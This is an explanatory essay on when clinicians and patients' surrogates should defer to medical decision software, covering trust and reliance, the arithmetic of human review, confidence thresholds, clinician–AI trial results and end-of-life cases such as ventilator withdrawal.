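# When should clinicians and patients defer to machines on ethically contested decisions?

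## What it means to defer to a machine

Medical decision systems are computer programs that take in information about a patient and produce something a clinician can act on, such as a warning, a risk score or a recommended treatment. A few now start the treatment themselves. These systems are spreading. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the set of codes that American doctors use to report their services. The set contained one code for an AI service in 2021, and its editors have since accepted 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Usually a person still has to decide how much weight to give the program's output before it affects the patient. That decision is hard when the question is factual, and harder when people's values also differ, as they do over keeping a gravely ill patient on life support.

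Here, deferring to a machine means adopting its output in place of one's own judgement. A doctor who reads a scan herself and reaches the same conclusion as the software is agreeing with it. She defers if she accepts its conclusion in place of her own, though the patient's record may look the same in both cases. Only humans defer in this sense. A system that passes a case to a human "hands it over", although machine-learning papers call this "deferral". The reviewer is the human who sees the output and has the power to change it, and a reviewer who replaces the output overrides it. Reviewers are usually clinicians, but a relative deciding for an unconscious patient can also be one.

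### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's belief that a system will serve them well in a situation where they could be harmed. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, whatever they believe about it. Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to do the task.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They classify trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because trust is not the only thing that affects whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A nurse may have little trust in an alarm but still follow it every time because hospital protocol requires it. A ward's 95 per cent acceptance rate for a system's recommendations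 is therefore a measure of reliance, and may reveal very little about trust.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the kind of case at hand. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. They also define resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability. A doctor who trusts a program that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity, their other measure, is the degree to which trust is placed in a particular function, or in the system's state at a particular moment, rather than in the system as a whole.

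A warning model for kidney injury after heart surgery shows why trust in a machine should be specific to each kind of output. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review of the medical evidence, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) report a study of 7,507 patients, of whom 22.6 per cent developed the injury. For injury within 12 hours, the model had a sensitivity of 78.0 per cent (the share of injured patients it flagged) and a specificity of 78.9 per cent (the share of uninjured patients it did not flag). At those rates, among 1,000 patients with the same frequency of injury, the model would give about 176 true alarms and 163 false ones, and would miss about 50 injuries among the 661 patients it did not flag. An alarm would be right about half the time, and the absence of one about 92 per cent of the time. A nurse who trusts both equally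 will misjudge at least one of them. She may still be wise to order a blood test after every alarm, since the test costs little and the trust an action needs depends on the action.

Trust can rest on more than a track record. Lee and See distinguish performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A nurse using a kidney alarm mostly needs to know about its performance. A relative who reads a recommendation to stop life support has more reason to ask about purpose, including whether the designers meant to serve the patient or to free a bed.

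### Misuse, disuse and the single wrong answer

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped.

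False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. If the kidney model had the same error rates on a ward where only 2 per cent of patients develop the injury, it would produce about 16 true alarms and 207 false ones among 1,000 patients, so 93 per cent of alarms would be false. Staff who began to ignore the alarms would be neglecting the system because they had learned from experience that most alarms were false.

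Over-reliance is accepting a single output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Neither proves that the reviewer's trust was badly calibrated. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and the reviewer cannot tell which five outputs are wrong, accepting all 100 may be the best available policy, even though it produces five cases of over-reliance. The reviewer is at fault only when they fail to weigh available evidence against the output, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.

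### Four working arrangements

How much a reviewer's judgement can achieve depends on the reviewer's place in the process. Four arrangements cover most of medicine, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the human does nothing. They correspond fairly well to the categories in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which classifies medical software by its output. The AMA's editors revised the appendix in May 2026, with effect from 1 January 2027, according to the AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*.

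| Arrangement | If the human does nothing | Nearest AMA category |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | The output has no effect | Assistive or augmentative |
| The machine proposes and a human approves | The proposal lapses or waits | Autonomous, Level I |
| The machine acts unless a human vetoes | The machine's action goes ahead | Autonomous, Level II |
| The machine acts alone | The action has already happened | Autonomous, Level III |

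The kidney alarm is an example of advice. It alerts staff that a patient is at risk, and they work out what to do. If an insulin program drafted a new dose but could not change the prescription until a doctor signed, that would be proposal and approval. The doctor would start with a finished decision, and signing it takes less work than thinking the dose through.

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the veto arrangement in 562 patients with advanced cancer, whom an algorithm had picked out from electronic health records. In one group, an order for a specialist palliative care consultation (care aimed at comfort and symptoms) went ahead by default unless the clinician opted out and gave a justification. Consultations took place for 44 per cent of these patients, compared with 8 per cent under usual care.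 Drug treatment of the cancer near the end of life was also less common, at 6 per cent compared with 16 per cent. The gap in consultations is very large for an intervention that took no option away from the clinician, though the trial cannot show how much the default and the demand for a justification each contributed.

Utah is testing the fourth arrangement. Since December 2025, a program from the start-up Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) explains that the patient picks a medicine from a list of earlier prescriptions and answers clinical questions, and that the program sends the order straight to the pharmacy if it finds a renewal appropriate. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the program can renew 190 common medicines, but no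 pain drugs, ADHD drugs or injectables. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the program handles the class on its own and hands over only the cases it rates as uncertain. State officials waived the legal requirements that blocked the pilot, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In July, Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) reported that the state's medical board wants the pilot halted.

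This last row matches the AMA's scheme least closely. Level III software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes, but the AMA still requires doctors to oversee it and review its performance, typically over many interventions. The scheme has no category for software that works without a doctor's oversight.

A system's official role can also differ from its actual one. Leivaditis and colleagues point out that a nominally advisory system carries great weight if clinicians routinely follow it or if the institution makes it hard to depart from. A risk score that in practice determines who gets an operation functions as a veto, even if staff call it advice.

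### Bainbridge's ironies

All but the most automatic of these arrangements rely on a human to catch the machine's mistakes, and even a machine that acts alone may hand over the cases it cannot manage. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that human may be badly placed to help. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers often regarded the operator as unreliable and tried to remove him. They left him the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with the job of watching the rest.

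Bainbridge argued that skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often, and they build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more than average skill. Operators working by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but an emergency does not allow time for that. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in human training. She also noted a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation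 would not have those skills.

Monitoring the computer is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. A deeper difficulty is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check it.

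Her argument draws on earlier studies and engineering practice, and it does not measure how fast a doctor's judgement fades. Its reasoning still applies to doctors. If a program renews the routine prescriptions and hands over the doubtful ones, the doctor sees the hard cases without the ordinary ones, though she learned to recognise hard cases by comparing the two.

### A patient who cannot speak

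An invented case brings these problems together. A 58-year-old woman has a severe brain injury. She is unconscious, a ventilator breathes for her, and she left no written instructions. Her daughter is her surrogate, the person who decides for a patient unable to decide. The hospital uses a system that gives the daughter and the intensive-care doctor three outputs:

- a survival estimate: a 40 per cent chance that she will be alive in six months if ventilation continues;
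- a preference prediction: a 70 per cent probability that she would not want ventilation to continue;
- a recommendation: stop ventilation.

Doctors can partly check the survival estimate against what happens to patients. If the estimate is accurate, about 40 of every 100 patients given a 40 per cent chance should be alive six months later, though her own survival or death would not show that the figure was wrong. The check works only for patients who stay on the ventilator. If doctors withdraw it from those with poor estimates, most of them will die, and their deaths will seem to confirm the estimates. Leivaditis and colleagues warn of this self-fulfilling prophecy and argue that a predicted risk of death should inform, but not settle, a decision to withdraw treatment.

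No such event is likely for the preference prediction. If she dies, nobody will learn what she would have chosen. If she recovers enough to answer, she will answer as someone who has lived through the injury, which doesn't establish what she would have said beforehand. Researchers can test a prediction model on people who can still speak, but that is indirect evidence about her.

No later outcome can verify the recommendation. If ventilation stops and she dies, that was the expected result and doesn't show that stopping was right. If it continues and she survives with grave disability, her daughter may be grateful while the doctor remains convinced that they harmed the patient, without either being mistaken about any fact.

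### Contested decisions and the limits of accuracy

A decision is ethically contested when informed people who agree on the facts still disagree about what to do, because they weigh values differently. The choice about the ventilator is contested in this sense, but a dispute between two radiologists over whether a scan shows fresh bleeding is not, since a further scan could settle it.

Simple arithmetic shows how the disagreement arises. Let *b* be the good of the patient's survival, in whatever condition it is likely to leave her, and *c* the burden of further intensive care, which she bears whether she lives or dies. If *p* is her chance of survival, continuing is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*. If the daughter thinks survival is worth five times the burden, she will want to continue at any chance above 20 per cent. The doctor thinks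 it is worth one and a half times the burden and would need a chance above 67 per cent. Both accept the estimate of 40 per cent, so the daughter wants to continue and the doctor does not. People do not think in such exact ratios, but any recommendation has to weigh survival against burden in some way.

A better prediction could end the disagreement, but only if it put her chances outside the range of 20 to 67 per cent. If an improved model put them at 10 per cent, both would stop, and at 80 per cent both would continue. Within that range they would still disagree, however accurate the model was.

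Accuracy figures measure how well outputs match a reference answer, and for predictions of death that answer is clear. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a British study of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery, in which machine-learning models scored about 0.834 and an established risk score roughly 0.818. These figures give the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had been assigned a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were modestly but genuinely better at ranking patients by risk. A patient with a 20 per cent risk of dying in surgery still has to weigh it against the risk of going without, and consider what she hopes to do with the time.

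Evaluators usually have to check a machine's recommendations against other people's judgement. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic told Utah's regulators its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases. This is the company's own measure of agreement with doctors, and for a sore throat such agreement is fair evidence that the recommendation is right. For the ventilator, a perfect match would show that the system weighs survival against burden as those doctors do, which doesn't help a daughter who weighs them differently.

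Leivaditis and colleagues argue that a surgeon who repeatedly disregards a strongly validated model without a defensible reason may still act as irresponsibly as one who follows it uncritically. That applies to the 40 per cent survival estimate too. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether a person may take a moral judgement on another's word. The doctor can over-rely on the survival estimate by accepting it when it is wrong, but anyone who accuses her of over-relying on the recommendation would first have to say whose weighing of the values at stake makes it wrong.

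## When deferring to the machine gives better decisions

Many questions that doctors put to software have answers that someone can eventually check. A biopsy, for example, shows whether a mole was cancerous. For these questions, whether a reviewer should defer depends largely on whether deferring leads to fewer errors, and that depends on the reviewer as well as the machine.

### The arithmetic of review

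Suppose a machine answers every case and a reviewer then keeps or overrides each answer. Three quantities determine how accurate the final decisions are:

- *p*, the machine's accuracy;
- *c*, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects;
- *w*, the share of the machine's right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

A final decision can be right in two ways. Either the machine was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, which happens in a share *p*(1 − *w*) of cases, or the machine was wrong and the reviewer put it right, which happens in a share (1 − *p*)*c*. The accuracy of the two together is therefore

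*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Without review, the accuracy is *p*. Subtracting *p* from the formula gives the change in accuracy due to review, (1 − *p*)*c* − *pw*. Review therefore helps only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pw*, which means the reviewer must correct more errors than she introduces.

A reviewer might correct 40 per cent of the machine's errors and overturn only 5 per cent of its right answers. If the machine is right 70 per cent of the time, her review raises accuracy to 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.785. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, her review lowers accuracy slightly, to 0.895. Her skill is the same, but in 1,000 cases the better machine makes only 100 errors, of which she corrects 40, and she overturns 45 of its 900 right answers.

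The break-even point is *p* = *c*/(*c* + *w*), which is about 0.889 for this reviewer. It depends only on the ratio of *c* to *w*, so halving her needless overrides or doubling the errors she catches would each raise it to 0.941.

The formula treats *c* and *w* as fixed, but in practice they vary. When developers improve a machine, the remaining errors are probably subtler, so *c* may fall as *p* rises. To correct an error, a reviewer must also find the right answer. With five possible diagnoses, a reviewer can rightly reject the machine's answer and then choose another wrong one, which the formula does not count as a correction.

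### When errors cost different amounts

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally harmful. To account for differences in harm, let *A* be the average harm the reviewer prevents when she corrects an error, and *B* the average harm she causes when she overturns a right answer. Review then reduces total harm if (1 − *p*)*cA* is greater than *pwB*. For the 90 per cent machine, this means 0.04*A* > 0.045*B*, so the errors she corrects must be, on average, more than 12.5 per cent worse than those she introduces.

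A rare catastrophe can easily change that balance. For example, the machine might sort 1,000 patients with chest pain and make 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 40 of them, including one that would have sent home a patient who was having a heart attack, but adds 45 of her own. If that one error counts as 100 units of harm and every other error, hers included, counts as one, the machine's errors would cause 199 units without review. With review, the 60 that remain and her 45 cause 105. Her review lowers accuracy by half a percentage point but nearly halves the harm.

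This argument for review needs evidence that reviewers catch catastrophic errors in particular and don't make such errors themselves. A trial of chest-pain decisions gives some reason for caution on the second point. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor whose symptoms called for full-dose aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Only 12 per cent of the physicians chose that at first, while 26 per cent chose a daily low dose of aspirin and an appointment a week later. Advice from the language model GPT-4 then raised their accuracy over four questions from 47 to 65 per cent when the patient was a white man, and from 63 to 80 per cent when the patient was a Black woman. If physicians like these could overturn a correct emergency referral,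 the harm from a single override could outweigh the benefit of many small corrections.

### Handing over only the doubtful cases

A hospital can have clinicians review only the difficult cases. Suppose the 90 per cent machine is right on 98 per cent of 500 plain cases and 82 per cent of 500 difficult ones. If the reviewer from the example above checks every case, accuracy falls to 89.5 per cent. If she checks only the difficult ones, it rises to about 91.6 per cent, and she reviews half as many cases.

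The simplest way to divide the cases is a confidence threshold. The machine attaches a probability to each output, keeps the cases above the threshold and hands the rest to a person. For this reviewer, the right threshold is her break-even point of 0.889 if she is equally good on plain and difficult cases. Utah's prescription program uses this type of rule when it hands over renewals it rates as uncertain.

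A threshold on the machine's confidence does not account for how well the doctor would do on the same case. If the doctor would decide unaided and has a 50 per cent chance of being right, the case should stay with the machine even if the machine's chance is only 60 per cent. Developers can instead train a model on past cases, the right answers and the clinicians' answers to predict which cases the clinicians will do better on than the machine. Someone has to collect the clinicians' answers, however, and they go out of date when the staff or their skills change.

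Both methods fail if the machine's confidence is inaccurate for the patients it is now used on. Suppose the machine reports 95 per cent confidence on 500 cases but is right on only 80 per cent of them at this hospital. A threshold of 0.889 would leave all 500 to the machine, and 400 of the decisions would be right. If the reviewer had seen those cases, 420 would have been right.

Changes in how common a disease is can produce errors of this size. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screening tool that is trained on data from a dengue outbreak and later diagnoses dengue too often. Suppose half the patients in the training data had dengue, and the tool reports 90 per cent confidence for a certain set of symptoms. Those symptoms must be nine times as common among patients with dengue as among the others. In a season when only 5 per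 cent of patients have dengue, the odds before considering symptoms are 1 to 19. Multiplying by nine gives odds of 9 to 19 for a patient with the same symptoms, a probability of about 32 per cent. The tool will still report 90 per cent unless someone corrects it.

A hospital can use its own records to test whether the machine's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Among 200 outputs with a stated confidence of 95 per cent, about 10 should be wrong, and 40 wrong ones would be a clear sign of overconfidence. The hospital has to repeat the test whenever the software changes. Goh and colleagues found that versions of ChatGPT available in May 2024 sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days for their chest-pain case, whereas the version in the trial had recommended the emergency department.

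Thresholds are harder to apply to large language models, the text-generating programs behind most recent medical assistants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that these models cannot yet express their uncertainty reliably, and that estimating it from outside is harder than it was for earlier predictive software. Developers may therefore need another signal to decide which cases to hand over.

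One possible test for when to defer is whether the system has found good evidence for its answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages that support its answer. After each of up to three rounds of searching, a language model judges whether the evidence is sufficient. It judged the evidence sufficient for only 45.5 per cent of 4,855 examination questions. At that rate, a clinic that deferred only when the evidence passed would leave more than half of its questions to doctors. It is also unclear whether answers that pass are more reliable than those that fail, because the accuracy comparison covered only questions that had passed.

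Physicians' judgements of the citations were more informative. On 192 questions that three physicians each rated, CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time when a majority thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8 per cent of the time otherwise. These figures fall on either side of the 0.889 threshold, so the imagined reviewer would do best to accept the supported answers and work on the rest. But the physicians had to read the citations first, which takes up some of the time that deferring is supposed to save.

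### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without the advice, so they usually record a first judgement, show the advice and then record a final judgement. Chanda and colleagues did this with 46 physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

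Von Felten and colleagues use a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues to set out the four outcomes that matter. These arise only when either the person or the machine, but not both, is right at first. The last column gives the number of each in the CORA study, calculated from the published rates and counts.

| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the machine | 110 |
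| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 17 |

Two rates summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first two rows in which the person moved to the right answer (110 of 171, or 64.3 per cent). Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the last two rows in which the person kept the right answer (31 of 48, or 64.6 per cent). Ideally both would be 100 per cent. Someone who accepted all advice would score 100 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignored it all would score the reverse, so both rates are needed to identify a reviewer who can tell good advice from bad.

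A hospital that knew only the overall self-reliance rate of 64.6 per cent would have a poor idea of how its doctors respond to CORA's wrong answers, because the rate varied widely with how physicians judged the citations. When a physician thought that none of the citations supported the wrong answer, self-reliance was 92 per cent (23 of 25 decisions). When at least one citation seemed to support it, self-reliance was 35 per cent (8 of 23). The numbers are small and the physicians themselves rated the citations, so the comparison does not prove that the citations caused physicians to defer.

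The larger gap in the measure is that it leaves out cases where the person and the machine agree from the start. The four outcomes cover only 219 of the 736 decisions. In another 473, physician and machine were both right at first, and in 44 both were wrong. Von Felten and colleagues explain that nobody can infer reliance when the first judgement matches the advice, since the person may have followed the machine or held to their own view. The 44 decisions where both were wrong are the worrying ones for safety. They make up nearly half of CORA's 92 errors and none ended in a right answer, yet they don't affect either rate.

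Such shared errors are unsurprising, because questions that are hard for a machine are often hard for doctors too. Before seeing any advice, the physicians were right on 73 per cent of the questions that CORA got right and on only 52 per cent of those it got wrong. A hospital that estimated *c* from its doctors' average accuracy would therefore overestimate how many errors they will catch.

Agreement with a machine's wrong answer does not prove over-reliance either. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them only in some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if the doctor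 could see it and 38.8 per cent if not. Most of the matching errors might therefore have happened without any advice. Over-reliance could explain the remaining 17 percentage points, but with so few doctors, that difference may be due to chance (*P* = 0.09).

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies that measured it objectively, but the studies used three conceptions of it, and 20 of the 22 tested novices. Studies like CORA, which recorded practising physicians' first judgements, are still unusual.

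### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

The counts from the CORA study also supply the three quantities in the accuracy formula. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so *p* was 87.5 per cent. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (*c* = 33.7 per cent), and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (*w* = 10.4 per cent). The formula gives 82.6 per cent, which is the accuracy that Chanda and colleagues report for physicians with CORA. That is almost 12 percentage points higher than the 70.8 per cent the physicians achieved alone, but about 5 points lower than CORA's own accuracy.

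The physicians and the machine could have made better decisions together than either made alone, which is called complementarity. If the physicians had always sided with whichever was right, their own judgment or the machine's, accuracy would have been 94.0 per cent. They knew enough to outperform the machine but could not tell reliably enough when to trust their own judgment over its.

Earlier research had found the same thing across many tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each tested humans alone, the machine alone and the two together. They measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, the combinations did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better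 alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

That average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both the humans and the machine when the humans were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the machine 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the machine again 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible and fits the formula, since such people would have a high *c* and a low *w*.

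In more than 95 per cent of the systems in this analysis, a human made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. Only three experiments divided the work between human and machine in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the argument for handing selected cases to machines still relies more on calculation than on experimental evidence.

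In the best-known medical example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians in late 2023 to use either GPT-4 and the usual reference sources or the usual sources only. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

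This result does not prove that doctors waste good advice, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The researchers wrote and refined the prompts for the GPT-4-only runs, while the physicians had to write their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the trial did not test any of the explanations for the gap, such as poor prompting or physicians dismissing correct suggestions. The result also depends on the task. In a trial of treatment decisions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, physicians with GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, that trial had 92 participants, and GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

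Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, then tested whether a better way of working with AI would close the gap. They gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to assess each case independently, then point out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. Some physicians consulted it first and others only after recording their own answers. Both groups clearly outperformed physicians with ordinary resources. The table compares this trial with the 2024 diagnosis trial and the CORA study, which also measured all three conditions.

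| Trial | Clinician without AI | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% or 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The preprint by Everett and colleagues reports the score for the AI alone as 90 per cent in its abstract and 87 per cent in its results. The AI scored highest on either figure, although its lead over the assisted physicians was not statistically significant.

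These newer trials confirm the earlier pattern that clinicians do better with a strong machine than without one, but no better than the machine alone. The shortfall is smaller than in the 2024 diagnosis trial, which suggests that how clinicians and the machine work together matters, though the tasks and scoring differ too much for a firm comparison. Wider reviews agree. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled clinical studies and found that in those with all three conditions, clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which Liu and colleagues found full complementarity less often than they had expected.

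Much of the enthusiasm for human oversight comes from a weaker comparison, between doctors with and without a machine's help. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the accuracy of senior orthopaedic physicians from 59 to 83 per cent and that of less senior ones from 42 to 69 per cent. Cusacovich and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that makes their assistant, report a rise from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. These gains are good evidence that the machine helps the doctor, but they do not show whether a doctor's review improves on the machine's output, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding which outputs to review.

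Better machines will make that question harder to avoid. The physicians in the CORA study used a version that ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model chosen because a clinic could install it on its own computers. Running on GPT-5, CORA answered 93.0 per cent of a larger set of questions correctly. If physicians corrected its wrong answers and overturned its right ones at the same rates as before, the joint accuracy would be about 86 per cent, so their involvement would lower accuracy by 7 percentage points instead of 5. The rates would surely change with a different model, but they would have to improve a good deal before physician review stopped lowering accuracy.

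Reviewers may improve if they get feedback on their decisions. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that participants were told the right answer in only 10 of the 74 papers. In the others, people had little chance to learn when the machine was reliable. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies with feedback (*g* = 0.12) than in those without (*g* = −0.17). This evidence is tentative, because neither figure is clearly different from zero and no study varied the feedback experimentally. Feedback is also hard to provide in medicine, where a doctor may learn the true diagnosis months later or never.

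Another possibility is to take the final choice away from the individual reviewer. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and machine judgements reliably produces better results than either source alone. In a study by Lam and colleagues, pooled input from physicians also improved language models' diagnoses, according to a trade-press report, *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*. But independence is hard to preserve, and a second opinion that relies on the first can repeat its mistakes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, transcripts suggested that GPT-4's supposedly independent assessment drew on the answers physicians had already typed in.

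All the figures in the table come from written cases or examination questions, where the clinician and the machine had much the same information. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured what happened to patients. At the bedside, a doctor can notice that a patient is greyer than yesterday, or hear from a relative that the medication list is wrong. A doctor who knows something the machine does not can correct errors that rereading the same text would not reveal, so her override deserves more weight than these trials suggest.

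## Decisions with no agreed right answer

The formula for the value of review requires a right answer for every case. Without one, nobody can say how accurate the machine is, or whether an override corrected an error or introduced one. People who disagree about the right answers can calculate different accuracies for the same machine.

A system's accuracy can vary widely depending on whose standard is used to judge it. In the ventilator case, the daughter would continue treatment at any chance of survival above 20 per cent, and the doctor only above 67 per cent. Suppose the hospital's system recommends continuing above 50 per cent and assesses 100 patients whose chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. It is wrong about the 30 patients between 20 and 50 per cent by the daughter's standard, so its accuracy is 70 per cent. If the doctor's standard is used instead, it is wrong about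 the 17 between 50 and 67 per cent, and its accuracy is 83 per cent. If the doctor then reviews every case and stops treatment for those 17, the accuracy of the decisions rises to 100 per cent by the doctor's standard but falls to 53 per cent by the daughter's.

More data would not show which set of figures to use. The hospital therefore can't use accuracy to decide how much to trust the recommendation, or use a log of overrides to judge whether its reviewers are any good. It can still find faults that make a system unreliable by anyone's standard, such as changing its recommendation when someone lists the same symptoms in a different order, or recommending stopping because it has the wrong age on file. A system that passes such tests weighs values consistently, but the patient might have rejected the way it weighs them.

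### Three questions inside one recommendation

A recommendation to stop ventilation combines a forecast of the outcome, a claim about what the patient would have wanted, and a weighing of survival against burden. A reviewer can have good evidence for deferring to a machine's forecast without having any for deferring to how it weighs survival against burden.

Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, draw a similar distinction in disputes about futile treatment, meaning treatment that is unlikely to work or not worth pursuing. They argue that finding out how likely a treatment is to help is a different problem from deciding what likelihood is too low to justify continuing it. Any cut-off, whether 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, is a value judgement.

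A system's track record can justify deferring to its survival forecast. Prince and colleagues want such a system to be at least as accurate as the alternatives. They also want hospitals to validate it locally, because most medical AI learns from English-language data from the United States. But doctors' decisions can distort the track record. Suppose 100 patients would each have a 40 per cent chance of survival with continued ventilation, and doctors withdraw it from half of them. About 20 of the 100 survive. A model that learns from all 100 will give the next such patient a 20 per cent chance. Doctors may then withdraw treatment more often, which would lower the next estimate again.

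Prince and colleagues propose giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. If developers leave out the 50 patients who lost their ventilators, the estimate returns to 40 per cent, because 20 of the other 50 survived. This works only if both groups were equally ill. If doctors withdrew treatment from the sickest patients, a model trained on the rest will overestimate the chances of survival for people like them.

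The claim about the patient's wishes is also factual, but the evidence for it is indirect: what she said, how she lived, and how well the same method predicts other people's choices. Relatives, the natural comparison, misidentify the patient's preference in a third to a half of cases, according to research that Prince and colleagues cite. A model that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have wanted, called a preference predictor, might deserve deference if it did clearly better. But about 30 per cent of patients change their end-of-life preferences over time, so a correct prediction of what she wanted last year could be wrong about her now. Prince and colleagues add that if patients would rather have a relative decide, knowing that the relative is less accurate, respect for their autonomy may rule out relying on the machine alone.

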